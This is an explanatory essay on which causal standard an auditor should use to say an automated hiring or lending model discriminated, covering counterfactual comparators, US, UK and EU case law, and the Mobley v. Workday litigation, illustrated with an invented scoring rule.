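# Which causal standard an audit should use to say a model discriminated

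## What an auditor must decide before saying a model discriminated

A decision model is a program that turns facts about a person into a decision about that person. Employers use such models to screen job applicants, lenders to approve loans, and public agencies to allocate services. Many models combine the facts into a score, then compare the score with a threshold. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes hiring software that works this way. A candidate with features *x* receives a score *s(x)*, and advances or not depending on which side of the threshold the score falls.

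A discrimination audit examines whether a model treats people worse, or leaves them worse off, because of a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, sex or age that the law forbids using as a basis for certain decisions. Civil society groups, private firms and regulators all audit AI systems. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) uses "audit" for any method of evaluating and testing these systems. Some audits report only rates. New York City, for instance, requires an annual independent audit of automated hiring tools, and the auditor must report the share of each group that the tool selects and the ratios between those shares.

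An auditor who writes that a model *discriminated* is claiming that a protected attribute made some kind of difference to a decision. Before making that causal claim, the auditor has to decide what kind of difference counts and what else about the person would have changed if the attribute had been different.

### Gaps between groups

Suppose a model rejects 40 of 100 applicants from the protected group and 20 of 100 from everyone else. The selection rates are 60 and 80 percent, so the protected group's rate is 75 percent of the other group's. This fails the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as a sign of unlawful impact.

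Two different models could produce these figures. The first does not use group membership. It rejects everyone who lacks a forklift certificate, which includes 40 people in the protected group and 20 in the other. The second rejects 20 people in each group for lacking a certificate, then rejects 20 more members of the protected group because they are members. Even an auditor who knew that the second model was in use could not tell from the rates which 20 of the protected group's 40 rejections were due to membership.

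Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, argue that statistical measures alone cannot separate the mechanisms behind a disparity, even with unlimited data. Their opening example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973 the six largest departments together admitted about 44 percent of the men who applied and 30 percent of the women. Yet four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men, and one admitted 82 percent of women and 62 percent of men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Whether Berkeley discriminated then depends partly on why women chose those departments and whether the university should be held responsible for that choice, and admission rates are not enough to determine either.

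Inferring group outcomes from a model's weights is just as risky as the reverse. Austria's public employment service built a system called AMAS to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. According to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, the service's documentation included an illustrative model that subtracted 0.14 from a person's score for being female. When Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) applied this model to records of young job seekers in Vienna, in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, it tended to place women wrongly in the group with high chances, despite the negative weight. The service did not prioritise that group for support, so the weight might have helped a woman get support if it lowered her score from just above the cut-off to below it.

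Carey and Wu (2022) point out in *The Fairness Field Guide* that group statistics offer guarantees only to the "average" member of a group, rather than to each individual applicant. Similarly, in law, statistics alone will not normally prove an individual case of disparate treatment, according to the Stanford AI Lab's guide to discrimination law for machine-learning researchers.

Barach proposes auditing one decision at a time instead. The method sets the protected attributes and their close proxies (variables that can stand in for them) to the values of the advantaged group, runs the model again and records whether the decision changes. On a standard set of US census records, reviewing the 5 percent of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55 percent of the harmed candidates, compared with 6 percent when reviewers chose cases by group membership. I would not read the 55 percent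 as a measure of how well the method finds discrimination in general.

Barach counts a candidate as harmed when this same re-run reverses the rejection, so the test partly assumes its own standard of causation. The test does establish that group membership is a poor predictor of which decisions would change.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination law divides most claims into two kinds. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means burdening one group more through a neutral practice that lacks sufficient justification. The rough equivalents in European and UK law are direct and indirect discrimination.

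Stanford AI Lab's guide illustrates the first kind with an employer whose rule is to dismiss anyone charged with stealing company property. The employer dismissed a Black employee under that rule but only suspended white employees facing the same charge. The dismissal looks consistent on its own, and the inconsistency appears only when the employees are compared. The comparison works because they are "similarly situated", with the same employer and the same accusation. In the forklift example, the model that rejects people for their membership raises a question of disparate treatment, while the model that screens only for the certificate raises a question of disparate impact, whose answer depends largely on whether the job requires the certificate.

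The legal status of disparate impact is disputed in the United States. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) considers the federal employment regulator's reading of it unconstitutional. That opinion does not amend the statute or end private claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026).

Both definitions are hard to apply to software. Disparate treatment traditionally involves intent, which a scoring formula does not have. Fairness researchers often avoid this problem by equating disparate treatment with the use of a protected variable, a simplification that *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) criticises. Plečko and Bareinboim more carefully interpret the rule against disparate treatment as requiring that the protected attribute have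 no direct effect on the outcome. In their account, the rule against disparate impact, at its most demanding, requires that the attribute have no effect at all, and business necessity determines how close to that extreme the requirement should be in a given case.

Either way, much depends on what "because of" means in the first definition. The causal standards an auditor can choose from are competing interpretations of that phrase.

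### Counterfactuals, causal graphs and mediators

A *counterfactual* is a statement of what would have happened had some fact been different, such as "had this applicant been a man, the model would have accepted him." Statisticians often write such statements in terms of *potential outcomes*, the decisions that one person would receive under each value of the protected attribute. Let Y(1) be the decision if the applicant belongs to the protected group and Y(0) the decision if not. A real applicant receives only one of these two decisions.

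*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) applies this notation to prosecutors who read an arrest report and decide whether to bring charges. Y(b) is the decision if the prosecutor perceives the arrested person as Black, and Y(w) is the decision if the prosecutor perceives the same person as white. The paper measures discrimination as the average of Y(b) − Y(w) among people the police have already arrested.

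That choice determines whose discrimination the study measures. An officer's biased arrest may have brought someone's case to the prosecutor, but the measure captures only what the prosecutor did next. An auditor of a hiring model must likewise separate the model's effect from whatever shaped the applicant pool. The measure is also an average, so it can hide individual effects. If race causes ten people to lose a favourable decision and ten others to gain one, the average effect is zero.

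The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adopts the maxim "no causation without manipulation" and classes race as an ill-defined intervention, because it is hard to imagine an experiment that changes a person's race. Experimenters usually change *perceived* race instead, for example by putting a different name on a CV. An auditor with access to a model can edit the file, run the program again and see the second decision, which is impossible with a prosecutor who has already read the report. However, it is hard to know what the rest of the edited file should contain.

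A causal graph makes that problem visible. Each arrow runs from a cause to something it affects:

```
Group ----------------------> Decision
  |                              ^
  |                              |
  +--------> Postcode -----------+
```

Group membership affects the decision directly, because the model uses it. It also affects where people live, and the model uses their postcode. Postcode is therefore a *mediator*, a variable through which the protected attribute affects the decision. Department choice is also a mediator in the Berkeley case.

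An auditor must decide whether the applicant's postcode should change when the group changes. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, illustrates this choice with a prosecutor's file. One comparison is between a Black and a white arrestee who were both arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn. Another moves the white arrestee to the Upper East Side, where a white arrestee is more likely to live. Leavitt treats both as legitimate causal comparisons for different questions, and shows that the choice can change the result. In a reanalysis of an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Hispanic voters showed no detectable preference for a Hispanic candidate when all other traits stayed equal, but they did show one when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity.

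To compute a counterfactual for a particular person, an auditor needs a causal graph and a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on others. These equations form a *structural causal model*. In Carey and Wu's formal definition, the model consists of background variables that it leaves unexplained, variables that it explains, an equation for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The auditor uses what is known about the person to narrow down the background variables, sets the attribute to its other value, and then works through the equations again to obtain the new decision. Carey and Wu regard this framework and potential outcomes as logically equivalent, but in practice a structural model usually comes with the whole graph, which allows an auditor to study each causal route separately.

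### A scoring rule and four rejected applicants

A small invented hiring model is enough to show where the causal standards part ways. Points count against the applicant, and the model rejects anyone with 10 or more. A marker of membership in the protected group adds 4 points, a flagged postcode adds 3, a failed skills test adds 7 and a missing licence adds 12. With each variable equal to 1 when the item is present and 0 when it is absent, the rule is:

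score = 4 × marker + 3 × postcode + 7 × failed test + 12 × missing licence

reject if score ≥ 10

Four applicants from the protected group apply, and the model rejects all of them.

| Applicant | Marker | Flagged postcode | Failed test | Missing licence | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 4 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 11 |
| Q | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| R | 4 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 23 |
| S | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 16 |

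An auditor can use the rule to work out how the model responds to any file, but not how the applicants' lives would have differed had they belonged to the other group. That information has to come from elsewhere, so here we assume that Q would have lived at an unflagged postcode, that the other three would have had the same postcodes as now, and that nobody's test result or licence would have changed. A real audit would need evidence about housing and segregation in place of these assumptions, and people could reasonably dispute that evidence.

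The example is also easier to audit than most real models because it has an explicit marker with a known weight. The Austrian documentation came close to providing this. Many models have no such marker and carry the same information through proxies.

Three standards compete to say whether the protected attribute caused one of these rejections:

- Under *but-for causation*, it did if the model would not have rejected the applicant without the attribute.
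- Under the *motivating-factor test*, it is enough that the attribute played a part in the rejection, even if other factors would have produced the same result.
- Under a *path-specific counterfactual* standard, the attribute must have changed the decision along causal routes that count as forbidden, and which routes those are is, in the words of *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017), a "domain specific issue".

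These standards will give different answers when applied to P, Q, R and S, and the answer for Q can also depend on whether the postcode changes with the group.

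## Finding the causal standard that the law requires

Under US law, the causal standard depends on the statute behind the claim, and one rejection can lead to claims under several statutes. A Black applicant aged 55 might sue over race under both Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, and section 1981, an 1866 law on the equal right to make contracts. The same applicant might also sue over age under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA). These claims have different rules on how much race or age must have contributed to the rejection, and on whether the applicant or the employer has to prove it.

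### Title VII and the shifting burden

Title VII forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the Supreme Court had to decide what those words require. Ann Hopkins was a senior manager at an accounting firm and the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership in 1982. The firm put her candidacy on hold, and her office later declined to propose her again. Some partners complained that she was harsh with staff, which was a lawful reason not to promote her. Others objected to her as a woman. One suggested that she take a course at charm school, and the partner who explained the decision to her advised her to walk, talk and dress "more femininely".

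Nobody could hold the partners' vote again without the stereotypes, so the justices had to decide which side should lose if a court could not tell how that vote would have gone. No opinion won a majority, but six justices agreed that the burden should pass to the firm once Hopkins had shown that her sex played a large enough part. Price Waterhouse could then avoid liability only by proving that it would probably have made the same decision anyway. The trial court later found that the firm had not proved this and ordered it to make Hopkins a partner.

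Congress amended Title VII in 1991 so that a plaintiff establishes a violation by showing that the attribute was a motivating factor. The same-decision defence no longer defeats the claim and only limits what the plaintiff can win. If the employer proves it, the court can still declare that the employer broke the law, order it to change its conduct and award lawyers' fees. The court cannot award damages or order the employer to hire or promote the plaintiff.

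In the invented hiring model, applicant R scored 23, including 4 points for group membership. Without those 4 points, R would have scored 19, still far above the rejection threshold of 10. If a court accepted the points as a motivating factor, R would win under Title VII but get neither the job nor damages. Applicant P scored 11 and without the 4 points would have scored 7 and passed, so the employer would have no same-decision defence against P.

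Most plaintiffs have no scoring rule to inspect, so courts also let them build a case by elimination, following *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The plaintiff shows, for example, that she was qualified and that the employer rejected her and kept looking for candidates. The employer must then state a lawful reason but need not prove it, and the plaintiff must persuade the court that this reason is a pretext. This procedure organises the evidence and leaves the burden of persuasion on the plaintiff throughout.

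### Claims that require but-for cause

The 1991 amendment covers the attributes listed in Title VII, and the Supreme Court has refused to extend it. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), a 54-year-old insurance employee said his company had demoted him because of his age. Five justices held that "because of" in the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) means but-for cause, and that the burden of persuasion never moves to the employer. They reasoned partly that Congress had also amended the ADEA in 1991 but had not added the motivating-factor language.

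*University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013) applied but-for cause to retaliation claims under Title VII, in which a worker says an employer punished them for complaining about discrimination. *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) did the same for section 1981. An appeals court had ruled that a Black-owned television company could sue Comcast for refusing to carry its channels if race played any role in the refusal. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that standard and described but-for cause as the default rule in federal law, which Congress can replace.

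A but-for cause does not have to be the only cause, as the Court repeated in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). Applicant P's failed test and P's group membership are both but-for causes of the rejection, because removing either brings the score below 10.

Justice Breyer, dissenting in *Gross*, argued that but-for cause suits physical events better than motives. A court can work out whether a driver's speed caused a collision, but it has to guess what an employer would have done with different thoughts. The objection is much weaker when a fixed formula makes the decision, because an auditor can change the file and run the formula again. It still applies when a recruiter sees the score and then decides.

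The ADEA sets a different rule for federal employees. Personnel actions affecting them must be "free from any discrimination based on age", and in *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020) the Court read those words to cover how a decision is made as well as its result. Justice Alito's opinion gave an example that resembles automated scoring. A 35-year-old candidate has 90 points and a 55-year-old has 85. The employer takes 5 points off the older candidate because of age, leaving 80, and promotes the younger one. The employer has broken the law even though age did not change the outcome, since 85 points would also have lost.

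The older candidate in that example can get only forward-looking relief, such as an order to stop deducting points. To receive back pay or the promotion, the candidate must show that age was a but-for cause of the outcome. The table lists these rules for disparate treatment and the rules for constitutional claims.

| Law | Causal standard | Who must prove what | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
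| Title VII: race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Motivating factor | Plaintiff: the attribute contributed. Employer: same decision anyway | Job, back pay and capped damages; only a declaration, injunction and fees if the employer proves its defence |
| Title VII: retaliation | But-for cause | Plaintiff: no punishment without the complaint | Job, back pay and capped damages, or nothing |
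| ADEA: private employers | But-for cause | Plaintiff: different outcome without age | Job and back pay, doubled for wilful violations, or nothing |
| ADEA: federal employees | Age affected how the decision was made | Plaintiff: worse treatment because of age, plus a changed outcome for full relief | Forward-looking relief, or job and back pay |
| Section 1981: race in contracts | But-for cause | Plaintiff: no loss without race | Uncapped damages, or nothing |
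| Constitution: equal protection | Discriminatory purpose as a motivating factor | Plaintiff: purpose contributed. Government: same decision anyway | Injunction or damages; no damages if the government proves its defence |

Section 1981 is harder to satisfy than Title VII, but plaintiffs still use it because Title VII caps compensatory and punitive damages at $300,000, even for the largest employers. R could win a declaration under Title VII and lose outright under section 1981 on the same evidence.

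### Credit, housing and government decisions

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" attributes such as race, sex, marital status and age. The Fair Housing Act forbids refusing to sell or rent a home "because of" race and other attributes. The Supreme Court has not decided which causal standard applies to disparate treatment under either statute. Many lower courts have accepted proof that the attribute was one reason for a housing decision, although defendants can cite *Comcast* to argue that it must be a but-for cause. An auditor of a lending or tenant-screening model has good reason to report results under both standards.

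When a public agency runs the model, the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection also applies. *Washington v. Davis* (1976) requires the plaintiff to prove a discriminatory purpose, not just an unequal effect. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court added that officials must have chosen a policy "because of" its effect on a group, not merely known about that effect. If the plaintiff shows that such a purpose contributed to the decision, *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) lets the government respond that it would have made the same decision anyway. This is close to the *Price Waterhouse* rule, which Congress later changed.

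When a government score explicitly uses race as a variable, there is no need to look for a hidden purpose. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the University of Michigan gave applicants from certain minority groups 20 of the 100 points that guaranteed admission, and the Supreme Court struck the policy down. Challengers could seek an order against the policy without proving that they would otherwise have been admitted. Under *Texas v. Lesage* (1999), however, a university owes no damages if it would have rejected the applicant without considering race.

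### Direct discrimination in UK and EU law

The UK's Equality Act 2010 defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably "because of" a protected characteristic. Earlier British statutes said "on grounds of", and Parliament did not intend the new wording to change the test. The courts have applied the test in two ways.

*James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) concerned a swimming pool that let people in free once they reached state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, and only he had to pay. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination because he would have got in free but for his sex. The council's good intentions made no difference. That reasoning suits a scoring rule, which applies a criterion but has no intentions.

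Where the criterion is not discriminatory on its face, British courts examine the decision-maker's reasons. *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999) requires only that race had a significant influence on the outcome, and the Court of Appeal later explained that "significant" means more than trivial. An employer could therefore be liable to R as well as to P. When setting compensation, a tribunal would then consider the chance that R would have lost the job anyway, so British law can treat this question as a matter of degree, while US courts handle it with an all-or-nothing defence.

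EU directives still use "on grounds of". *CHEZ* (2015) concerned a Bulgarian company that placed electricity meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. The EU's Court of Justice held that such treatment is discriminatory if ethnic origin determined the decision to impose it. The Court has not developed a separate rule for mixed reasons comparable to the 1991 amendment.

In both systems, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the defendant must prove that there was none. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice added that an employer's refusal to give a rejected applicant any information can count among those facts. US law has no such general rule to help a plaintiff challenging a secret model.

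### What a disparate-impact claim has to prove

All the standards so far concern whether a protected attribute caused a decision. In a disparate-impact claim, the plaintiff has to show that an employer's practice caused a gap between groups, but does not have to show that race caused any particular rejection.

The counterfactual therefore changes the practice and leaves the applicants as they are. In the earlier example of a model that rejects everyone without a forklift certificate, an auditor would drop the certificate rule and check whether the gap closes. It would close completely, because the model rejects applicants for no other reason. The employer would then have to show that the job requires the certificate. Even if the employer shows this, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Title VII allows back pay and orders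 to hire in these cases, but no compensatory or punitive damages.

In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that this body of law works better on algorithms than on people. A plaintiff must identify a "particular employment practice". In 2011 that requirement helped defeat a challenge by 1.5 million women to Wal-Mart's pay and promotions, because thousands of managers had used their own discretion. An algorithm applies one set of criteria to everyone, and an expert can re-run it with altered inputs. Kim and Eisler attribute plaintiffs' low success rate to a lack of access to data, and think better access would help more than new legislation.

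The argument holds best for a single model with fixed settings. Commercial hiring software often lets each employer switch features on and adjust them, which brings back some of the Wal-Mart problem.

### The federal retreat since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then dropped the theory (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission did the same in August 2026 (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

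A June 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went beyond enforcement priorities and concluded that disparate-impact liability covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. On this reading, a disparity is evidence of motive, and it is no longer enough to show that a practice caused it. The opinion also treats aptitude tests and similar selection procedures as presumptively job-related and, according to National Law Review, requires plaintiffs to prove that a practice is unreasonable. That is hard to reconcile with the text of Title VII, which requires the employer to demonstrate job-relatedness and business necessity.

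Courts do not have to follow the opinion, but private plaintiffs may soon lose the four-fifths rule as a reference point. The rule is part of the EEOC's guidelines on employee selection, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October 2026 the agency had sent the White House a proposal to rescind those guidelines. In housing, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015) but required strong proof that the defendant's policy caused the disparity. In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its rules, so an auditor of a lending model has to check the current text.

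### State laws on automated decisions

States have moved in different directions. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. Disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent, so an audit that finds an unexplained gap between groups would not establish a violation. An explicit penalty for group membership would be much stronger evidence.

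Illinois took the opposite approach and amended its Human Rights Act to prohibit using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect, also in force since January 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). California applies its existing employment discrimination law, the Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA), to automated systems through regulations that took effect in October 2025. For disparate treatment, California courts require the protected attribute to have been a *substantial* motivating factor, which is more than Title VII requires, and a successful same-decision defence rules out damages.

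Under Connecticut's new law, according to Mills, an employer has been unable since October 2026 to defend a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of automated technology. The law also includes a causal test for the tool itself, because it covers technology whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, meaning that it meaningfully alters the outcome. An auditor who finds that sex strongly affects a score could therefore still have to show that recruiters paid attention to the score.

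Colorado's legislature postponed its 2024 AI Act to June 2026, then replaced it in May with SB 26-189, before the Act had applied. Many compliance guides describe the 2024 Act as a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and guides based on that text are no longer reliable.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched test of these rules is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every application failed. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

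Judge Rita Lin accepted that the software could have inferred Mobley's race and age from his CV, which listed Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, and a graduation date of 1995. But Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, and awareness of a harmful effect is not intent. He can ask to restore his intentional discrimination claims if he finds evidence of intent in Workday's records.

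On disparate impact, Lin relied on the number of rejections and their timing. One arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied. From these facts and the alleged bias in Workday's training data, she inferred that the software might be rejecting him on "a factor other than his qualifications, such as a protected trait". Her inference mixes the two causal questions, because a disparate-impact claim requires a practice that burdens a group, whether or not his race caused his rejections.

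The inference was enough to let the case continue, but it would be weak evidence in an audit. A hundred rejections of one CV are weaker evidence than rejections of a hundred different people, because any flaw in that CV would count against it each time. Quick rejections at night suggest automation, but they are not evidence that race affected the decisions.

In March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. Two federal appeals courts have held the opposite, as HR Dive points out. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately. The March order also dismissed a disability claim by a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the complaint lacked any explanation of how screening software could detect either condition.

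The plaintiff then added an account of how it might, through medical leave and work patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. Lin allowed the revised claim on June 22, 2026, along with claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, describe the ruling claim by claim. It left the case as follows:

| Claim | Status after June 2026 | Causal question |
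| --- | --- | --- |
| Intentional race and age discrimination (Title VII, section 1981, ADEA) | Dismissed in 2024; can return with new evidence | Did Workday design its tools to disfavour these groups? |
| Race and sex disparate impact (Title VII) | Continues for Black applicants and women; a claim for Asian Americans dismissed on procedural grounds | Do the tools cause a higher rejection rate for each group? |
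| Age disparate impact (ADEA) | Continues | Do the tools cause a higher rejection rate for people over 40? |
| Disability (Americans with Disabilities Act) | Continues, including the revised claim | Do the tools penalise signs of illness, such as gaps for medical leave? |
| California law (FEHA) | Continues | Did Workday's own conduct in California contribute to the rejections? |

Lin also dismissed the theories that Workday should be liable for hiring decisions as an employment agency, or as an employer because it uses the same procedures on its own staff. The surviving theory is that Workday is an agent to which employers delegated screening. In 2024 she tested this theory with a hypothetical vendor that secretly rejects all applicants from historically Black colleges. The employers would have no discriminatory intent, so without agency liability nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

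The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and moved to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments, several of which are about causation. Workday contends that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people, and that recruiters at each employer made the decisions. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

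Those are serious gaps if Workday describes the record correctly. A disparate-impact claim over age needs rejection rates by age, and nobody can calculate them without the applicants' ages. Workday's own bias tests might help, but the court ruled in June that attorney-client privilege protects them, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Another of Workday's arguments is less persuasive. The company says the plaintiffs report being rejected or hearing nothing both at the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at the nearly 500 that had not. But people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly have rejections to report, whichever software the employer used. A useful comparison would check whether, among all applicants at both sets of employers, the gap between older and younger people is wider where the features were on. Lin will hear both motions on March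 9, 2027.

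## Deciding what changes when only the protected attribute changes

Most of the legal standards for disparate treatment depend on how the same person would have fared without the protected attribute. To judge this, an auditor needs to compare the applicant with a *comparator*, a real or imagined person from another group. When a program makes the decision, the comparator is a second file, and the auditor has to choose the value of every field.

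Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, illustrate the choice with a university that grants tenure on publication counts alone. The university turns down Clara, who has 12 papers, and Mike, who also has 12, so on that comparison her sex made no difference. But Clara is a mother, and research on academic careers finds that parenthood reduces women's publications more than men's. If motherhood reduced her count by six papers, the man most comparable to her may be Vincent, who has 18 papers and tenure.

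Mike is a *ceteris paribus* comparator, meaning "all else equal". Write *x* for a person's other attributes and *a* for the protected attribute. Person *j* is then an all-else-equal comparator for person *i* when

d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ ε and aᵢ ≠ aⱼ

Here *d* measures how far apart the two people's other attributes are, and ε is the largest distance the auditor will accept. Setting ε to zero requires an exact match. Most tools for testing discrimination work this way.

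Vincent is a *mutatis mutandis* comparator, meaning "with the necessary changes made". His other attributes are the ones Clara would have had if her sex had not affected them. To construct him, an auditor needs a structural causal model with an equation for how motherhood affects publications, and the result depends on that equation. If the penalty were two papers, Vincent would have 14, and the auditor would have to find out whether the university gives tenure for 14. Alvarez and Ruggieri regard the two comparators as different targets for equality and do not claim that either is the right one.

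The same problem arises with Applicant Q, who scored 14 in the invented hiring model. The all-else-equal comparator loses the 4 points for the group marker but keeps the flagged postcode, so it scores 10 and still fails. The adjusted comparator also loses the 3 points for the postcode, so it scores 7 and passes. Group membership is therefore a but-for cause of Q's rejection only under the adjusted comparison.

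The adjusted comparator needs a rule for where to stop adjusting. Q's failed test stays in both files only on the assumption that Q would also have failed it as a member of the other group. An auditor who blamed the failure on worse schools would also remove the 7 points for the test, and could use similar reasoning to remove nearly every disadvantage in the file.

### What an auditor can edit

The simplest change is to edit one input field, such as by replacing "female" with "male". But this tests only that field, and the edited file may still list a women's college or a women's football team.

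If the model has no such field, an auditor can change a signal instead, usually a name. The best-known example is an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who sent employers otherwise similar CVs with stereotypically Black or white names. Researchers call this an audit study. Weinberger (2023) recounts in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that Bertrand and Mullainathan took candidate names from birth records and then surveyed people about them. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately Black names, because respondents did not perceive them that way.

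Greiner and Rubin (2011) proposed a third option, changing the decision-maker's *perception* of race, so that nobody has to imagine the applicant living a different life. Gaebler and colleagues used the same idea in their study of prosecutors. Greiner and Rubin tie the comparison to the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race. Weinberger objects that we can tell whether a hiring committee discriminated without knowing how many people sat on it or when each of them noticed an applicant's race. The proposal also leaves out any earlier discrimination, because a recruiter's perception cannot explain why an applicant has her present qualifications. In a scoring formula, the closest equivalent to a moment of perception is the step where group information enters the calculation.

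Sen and Wasow (2016) describe race as a "bundle of sticks", and an experiment changes one or a few of the sticks, such as a person's name or neighbourhood. This view makes experiments easier to design, but Weinberger argues that it leaves out why the change is relevant. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names specifically to give employers different information about race.

Changing one component at a time can also miss an effect, as Q's file shows:

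| Change to Q's file | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14 | Reject |
| Remove the group marker | 10 | Reject |
| Replace the flagged postcode | 11 | Reject |
| Do both | 7 | Accept |

An auditor who tested the marker and the postcode separately would find no effect on the decision either time. Changing the attribute together with everything that follows from it avoids this mistake.

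### What stayed the same in *Bostock*

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court had to choose a comparator for Gerald Bostock, a gay man who said a Georgia county had fired him because of his sexual orientation. Title VII lists sex but not sexual orientation as a protected attribute. Justice Gorsuch, writing for six justices, applied the but-for test, which he described as changing "one thing at a time" to see whether the outcome changes.

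In *Bostock and Conceptual Causation*, Krishnamurthi and Salib set out two ways to run that test. The first treats Bostock as a man who is attracted to men. If only his sex changes, the comparator is a woman attracted to men, whom the county would presumably have kept, so his sex was a but-for cause of his firing. The second treats him as a man who is homosexual. If only his sex changes, the comparator is a woman attracted to women. An employer that objects to all gay employees would have fired her too, so on this comparison his sex made no difference.

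The majority compared the gay man with a woman attracted to men. Gorsuch reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men punishes him for something it accepts in women. In his view, it did not matter that the employer would treat gay women equally badly. He also imagined a job application with a box for homosexual applicants to tick, and argued that nobody could write instructions for it without using the words "man", "woman" or "sex".

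Three justices dissented. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, wrote that the majority's claim to be merely enforcing the statute's terms was "preposterous". In his view, sexual orientation is a separate characteristic that Title VII does not cover, just like a person's zodiac sign. Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately that the ordinary meaning of "because of sex" does not include sexual orientation.

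Changing one thing at a time cannot settle this dispute, because a person's sex and the sex of the people they are attracted to together determine whether they are gay. If their sex changes, either their orientation or the sex they are attracted to must also change. The majority kept Bostock's attraction to men and let his orientation change, while the dissenters kept his orientation and changed whom he was attracted to.

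Berman and Krishnamurthi (2021) argue in *Bostock Was Bogus* that Gorsuch, writing for the majority, broke his own rule of changing only one thing, and that his use of the but-for test was "fatally flawed". They say the text of Title VII alone could not support the result on sexual orientation, though they find the ruling on transgender employees easier to defend. They still think the Court probably reached the correct legal result, and their objection is to textualism, the view that judges should follow only the words of a statute.

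Krishnamurthi had defended the majority's result a year earlier, in the essay with Salib, and that defence gives a reason to prefer one comparator. Imagine a company that hires white people who live locally and non-white people who do not, and calls anyone who fits this policy "normal". It rejects a white applicant from out of town as "abnormal". If only his race changes, he becomes "normal" and gets the job. If the auditor holds his "abnormality" fixed instead, his address has to change too, and the company still rejects him. It would be odd to conclude that his race played no part. The company defines its label by race and address, so an auditor should hold the address fixed and let the label change.

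Krishnamurthi and Salib generalise this into a test they call conceptual dependence. A decision is "because of" a protected attribute if nobody can tell whether the employer's criterion applies without considering that attribute. They offer this as one sufficient condition, not a full theory of causation. Labels such as "homosexual" meet the test, but Q's postcode does not, because anyone can look it up without knowing Q's race.

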